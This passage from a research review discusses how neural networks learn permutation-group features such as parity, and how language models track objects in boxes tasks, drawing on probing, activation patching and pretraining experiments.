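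These features explain why parity is available early to the models that use it, but not why only some runs separate parity from the rest of the state, because both kinds of model had the same targets, length and tokens.

### The order in which simpler networks learn group features

Theory gives one reason to expect networks to learn parity first, at least networks much simpler than transformers. Marchetti and colleagues study networks with a single hidden layer that predict the product of k group elements received at once. Their analysis breaks the group into irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks.

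S3 has three irreducible representations. The first assigns 1 to every permutation, so it carries no information about which permutation it was given. The second encodes parity by assigning 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The third assigns each permutation a two-by-two matrix that rotates or reflects a triangle.

If the initial weights are close to zero, the networks learn these representations one at a time. The next one they learn is the one with the highest score:

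score = sᵏ⁺¹ / (Cn)^((k−1)/2).

Here s measures how strongly the representation appears in the vectors that encode the group elements, and n is the number of rows in its matrices. C is 1 for real representations, including all those of S3, and 2 otherwise. If every element has its own input unit, s is 1 for every representation. Parity then scores 1 at any sequence length, while the triangle representation scores 0.71 for two updates and 0.04 for ten. Parity should therefore be learned first, by a margin that grows with sequence length. This prediction follows from the general preference for small matrices that Marchetti and colleagues state.

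The encoding can reverse the order. The triangle representation comes first at every length if its s is more than √2 times that of parity. Pretrained and randomly initialized transformers start with different token embeddings, which may be one way the starting weights influence whether parity comes first. This is speculation, because the theorem assumes a fixed encoding, while a transformer's token embeddings change during training.

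In S5, the next-smallest representations after parity have four-by-four matrices, and one of them is enough to determine where each object goes. If transformers learned representations in this order, a parity-associative S5 model would learn the positions of individual objects before the full state. The clusters that Li and colleagues found for object 1 are compatible with this. Measuring position accuracy during training would test it directly.

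The theory covers networks that are very different from a twelve-layer transformer. They have no attention and no targets for shorter products, and the number of hidden units they need for a perfect solution grows exponentially with k. The paper's construction uses about 23 million hidden units for ten updates in S3. Marchetti and colleagues also build deeper networks that merge pairs in about log₂ k layers, but they do not prove that training finds them. The theory also does not account for the associative models, where parity and state improve together. It predicts a single learning order for a given encoding, but runs that differ only in the order of their training data can learn different algorithms. The theory therefore identifies, at most, a tendency that other factors can override.

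### What unstable training does to negative results

Even an algorithm that training can find may not appear in a particular run. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, including parity, S5 and tasks with irreversible updates. On each automaton, some model exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the training length. They reported the best of 20 runs because they wanted to find out whether training could succeed at all.

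Individual runs were much less reliable, as their erratic training curves for parity and S5 show, so a single failed run would be weak evidence that an algorithm is out of reach. A high best score does not show that training usually succeeds, and accuracy alone does not show which algorithm produced it.

The same caution applies to the absence of the constant-depth algorithm. Each kind of model was trained on at most twelve data orders, so these runs could easily miss an algorithm that training finds only occasionally. The evidence is stronger when many kinds of model agree, but Li and colleagues labeled most of the runs in their comparison only from their accuracy after 10,000 steps. A model on its way to the constant-depth algorithm would probably learn parity before the signed count, so it would receive the parity-associative label.

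The claim that no model learned the signed count therefore rests on the smaller set of models that Li and colleagues trained fully and patched. Patching more of the models labelled parity-associative, using pairs whose final states have the same parity, would strengthen the claim. In these tests, a signed count should produce a sudden jump in the shortest effective prefix instead of repeated doubling.

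## Whether language models trained on text use these algorithms

The evidence for the associative and parity-associative algorithms comes from models trained on permutations, including some that were first pretrained on text. Li and colleagues note that pretrained models sometimes reuse existing circuits when they learn a related task, so the same algorithms might help ordinary language models follow stories or code. Testing this requires models with no special training on permutations and situations described in words.

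### Objects moving between boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave language models short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain and then describes up to 12 operations of three kinds:

- PUT adds a new object ("Put the watch into Box 1").
- REMOVE takes an object out ("Remove the jar from Box 2").
- MOVE transfers an object ("Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1").

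The text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

Tang and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, all released in 2023 or 2024. Most of the detailed results concern CodeLlama-13B, which does the task poorly. Without worked examples in the prompt, it listed the exact contents of a non-empty box 13% of the time after one operation on that box and 29% after two. Llama-3.1-70B reached 91% after one operation and 57% after seven when the prompt included two examples, but its prompts in the probing experiments included none. Tang and colleagues mostly analysed texts for which the model got the first object right, so their account mainly describes how the models succeed.

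### Collecting information at the last word

If a model kept a running record as it read, it would have the contents of all seven boxes stored by the end, whichever box the question named. To look for such a record, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the representation of the last word, "the". One set of probes predicted the location of every object mentioned in the text. Its accuracy stayed below 30% in every layer of CodeLlama-13B, against about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question named, and its accuracy reached nearly 90%, against 50% for guessing. The results for Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast.

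Probes on the full stop before the question gave no better results than probes on the last word, which may be a poor place to look for the other boxes' contents because the model no longer needs them there. Probes on the words of each operation also did not find the updated contents of the affected box.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel at the last word. If it instead applied the operations one by one across its layers after reaching the question, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. They found no such order.

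To find out how it does this for PUT, they replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from a different text. Four groups of heads turned out to matter, and they work in this order:

1. At the box number in the operation, early heads collect the position of the object in the text.
2. At the box number in the question, other heads look back to the earlier mention of the box and fetch that position.
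3. At the last word, a third group fetches the position from the question's box number.
4. In later layers, a fourth group attends to the object at that position and makes it a more likely answer.

The model processes objects from the opening list in the same four steps, although it uses some different attention heads. In both cases, the last word receives the object's position, not its name. When Tang and colleagues inserted a middle-layer representation from a second text, which had other objects in a different order, the model answered with the original text's objects at the positions from the second text.

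### The tag for removed objects

To handle REMOVE, the model must leave out an object that it would otherwise find this way. In CodeLlama-13B, adding a REMOVE sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the removed object's score rose least, so it fell in the ranking. This happened even when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question.

Tang and colleagues then trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. In REMOVE sentences, the probes detected removal at the object's name and the box number. To see which signal the model uses, they erased the directions the probes used, one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object's name in an early layer made the model list the removed object again, while erasing them at the box number had no effect. The model therefore relies on the tag at the object's name, which suppresses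 the object in every box, regardless of which box the sentence names. For MOVE, the model combines this tag with the signal that PUT leaves at the new box.

This shortcut causes no errors in the standard test, where each object occurs only once and every removal is valid. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and how many of those errors disappeared when the team erased the tag at the best single layer.

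| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: errors | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: errors | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The predictions held in all three situations for the smaller model and in the first two for the larger one. The repair's success also supports the claim that the tag causes many of these errors. But erasing the tag brings back objects that the text has correctly removed, so the repair only helps if we already know that the removal should not apply. The 50% in the last row is based on only about three errors.

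### Looking up objects without multiplying updates

CodeLlama-13B's apparent strategy and the associative algorithm both avoid going through the updates one at a time. The associative algorithm multiplies neighbouring updates, whereas CodeLlama-13B seems to leave each operation where it is in the text and read them all at the end.

The removal tags are more relevant to this difference than the probes for earlier box contents. If the model merged operations, later sentences should carry the effects of earlier ones, but the tags stay within their own sentences and do not accumulate. The probes do not establish the difference because earlier states would not appear at the last position in the associative algorithm either. That position holds products of the most recent updates until it holds the final state.

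The text about the peach provides a behavioural test for the associative algorithm, which merges updates. Merging "remove the peach from Box 1" with "put the peach in Box 0" gives an update that leaves the peach in Box 0, even if the removal applies to every box. CodeLlama-13B usually loses the peach, which suggests that it does not merge the two updates. Llama-3.1-70B almost never loses it, so the case against the associative algorithm is weaker for this larger model, which may merge the updates or may give more weight to the later sentence.

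A model also has little need to compose updates in the boxes task, because every operation names its object and the last operation that mentions the apple determines where it is. The permutation 213, by contrast, swaps whatever is in places 1 and 2, so a model needs to determine what those places contain. Tang and colleagues also suspect that naming the objects makes models less likely to build up a state. The tasks therefore differ as well as the training, so their finding is compatible with that of Li and colleagues. Adding operations such as "swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 3" would test whether the same models start to compose updates when lookup is not enough.

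### Swaps and rotations described in words

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) comes closer to that test. It places three to five named objects at named locations, describes a series of swaps, and asks gemma-4-26b for an immediate answer. The model always located an object moved by a single swap, and was right 88% to 94% of the time after two swaps. After three or four, accuracy fell to between 40% and 75%. The model still reported the last swap correctly every time, so it had not simply lost track of the text.

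Merging four swaps takes only two rounds, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the errors. With three or more swaps, the model also usually misplaced objects that were never swapped, even though the opening description gives their location. Neither an accurate associative algorithm nor a reliable lookup would make this error. The test measures only the model's answers, so it does not show what the model does instead.

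The small models in *Ceiling of a Task* trained directly on group elements, but the paper also tests Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a version of the A5 word problem stated in words. In this version, each of the 60 elements has the name of an orientation of an object. The prompt gives the starting orientation, a list of 4 to 16 rotations, and a table for each rotation that shows where it leads from every orientation. The models had to name the final orientation in 200 problems for each list length.

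With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. No model solved more than 7.5% of the problems with more than eight. Without written reasoning, or with filler in its place, no model exceeded 3% at any length, or six correct answers out of 200. Guessing would give three or four on average. Written reasoning helped only when the model could use at least 512 tokens.

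A shortage of layers is again unlikely to explain the failures without reasoning, since they occur even with four rotations. The models also did no better on the solvable groups Z60 and A4 × Z5. The format is a more likely cause, because the small models learned one multiplication table over many repetitions, while the Qwen3 models had to read an unfamiliar one from the prompt. To merge two rotations, they would have to combine two tables of 60 entries in a single pass. The result shows that these models cannot do this on demand, but not whether they compose more familiar updates.

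Even with written reasoning, the models were unreliable. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of problems with four rotations. If it made independent errors at a constant rate, that would mean 89% accuracy per rotation, and it would solve about 38% of problems with eight rotations and 24% with twelve. It solved fewer in both cases, so keeping track of a longer problem evidently causes additional errors.

Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps in the boxes task because it splits the text into shorter stretches. The removal signal at the box number weakens as operations accumulate, so it would stay strong over a shorter stretch. However, their interventions indicate that the models use only the signal at the object's name, which remains fairly stable. The explanation therefore works only if written reasoning also makes the models rely on the signal at the box number.

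### What pretraining data changes

In the permutation experiments, pretraining could change which algorithm a model learned. For language models trained on text, researchers have mostly measured its effect on accuracy. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared models with versions trained further on code. They used an earlier form of the boxes task and reported accuracy separately for boxes that no operation affected, because a model can get those right by copying the opening description. Llama 7B was right for 98% of the unaffected boxes and 4% of the others.

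Further training on code clearly improved tracking in Llama 2 13B and 70B and in DeepSeek 7B, but only slightly in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. Further training on mathematics brought little or no improvement. The code models also trained for longer, on 500 billion extra tokens for Code Llama and two trillion for DeepSeek-Coder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of code. A version of each base model trained further on the same amount of ordinary text would be a better control.

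Kim and colleagues suggest that code helps because writing it correctly requires tracking the values of variables, but they leave the mechanism to later work. Tang and colleagues found the removal tag in Code Llama-13B, one of the models that improved, so code training evidently did not prevent this shortcut. Running the same interventions on Llama 2 13B would show whether code training changed the mechanism or made an existing one more reliable.

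Code may matter less when the text reads more like a story. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short narratives in which a character tidies a room and moves up to four objects. They counted a model as correct if it gave a higher probability to a continuation that put the object in the right place than to one that put it in the wrong place. Human participants, who chose between two answers, were right 79% of the time. Accuracy rose from 54% in the smallest Pythia model to 90% in the largest, reaching human level at 410 million parameters.

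Choosing between two continuations is easier than listing a box's contents, and a model can often choose correctly by finding the last place mentioned with the object. Drożdż and Heilbron also point out that Pythia's pretraining data contains code, so they cannot tell whether code is necessary. They add that accuracy does not show which algorithm a model uses.

More controlled evidence comes from training briefly on artificial data before text. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to predict the contents of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. This stage used about 1% as many tokens as the text pretraining that followed. After fine-tuning, the models scored up to 3.9 points higher out of 100 on questions that require several facts in sequence, although they predicted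 ordinary text about equally well. Training on a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, did not help. Both tasks involve tracking a changing list, so practice at state tracking in general cannot explain the gain.

In a further test, four-layer models read the links of a ten-node cycle in random order and had to find the node up to four steps ahead. This amounts to applying one permutation repeatedly to a single object. Models first trained on stacks became nearly perfect, while the others still failed at four steps. The accuracies don't show whether a model takes the steps one at a time or computes two-step moves and combines them, but patching activations as it answers four-step questions could.

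Such training may also help by improving retrieval. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested artificial data in models with up to seven billion parameters. General performance improved only after artificial tasks that made the models better at retrieving text from far back. The researchers measured this ability by having models repeat a list of nouns. The strategy that Tang and colleagues found depends on this kind of retrieval, so pretraining might improve tracking without teaching a model to compose updates. None of the ten general benchmarks tests entity tracking, so this link remains a hypothesis.
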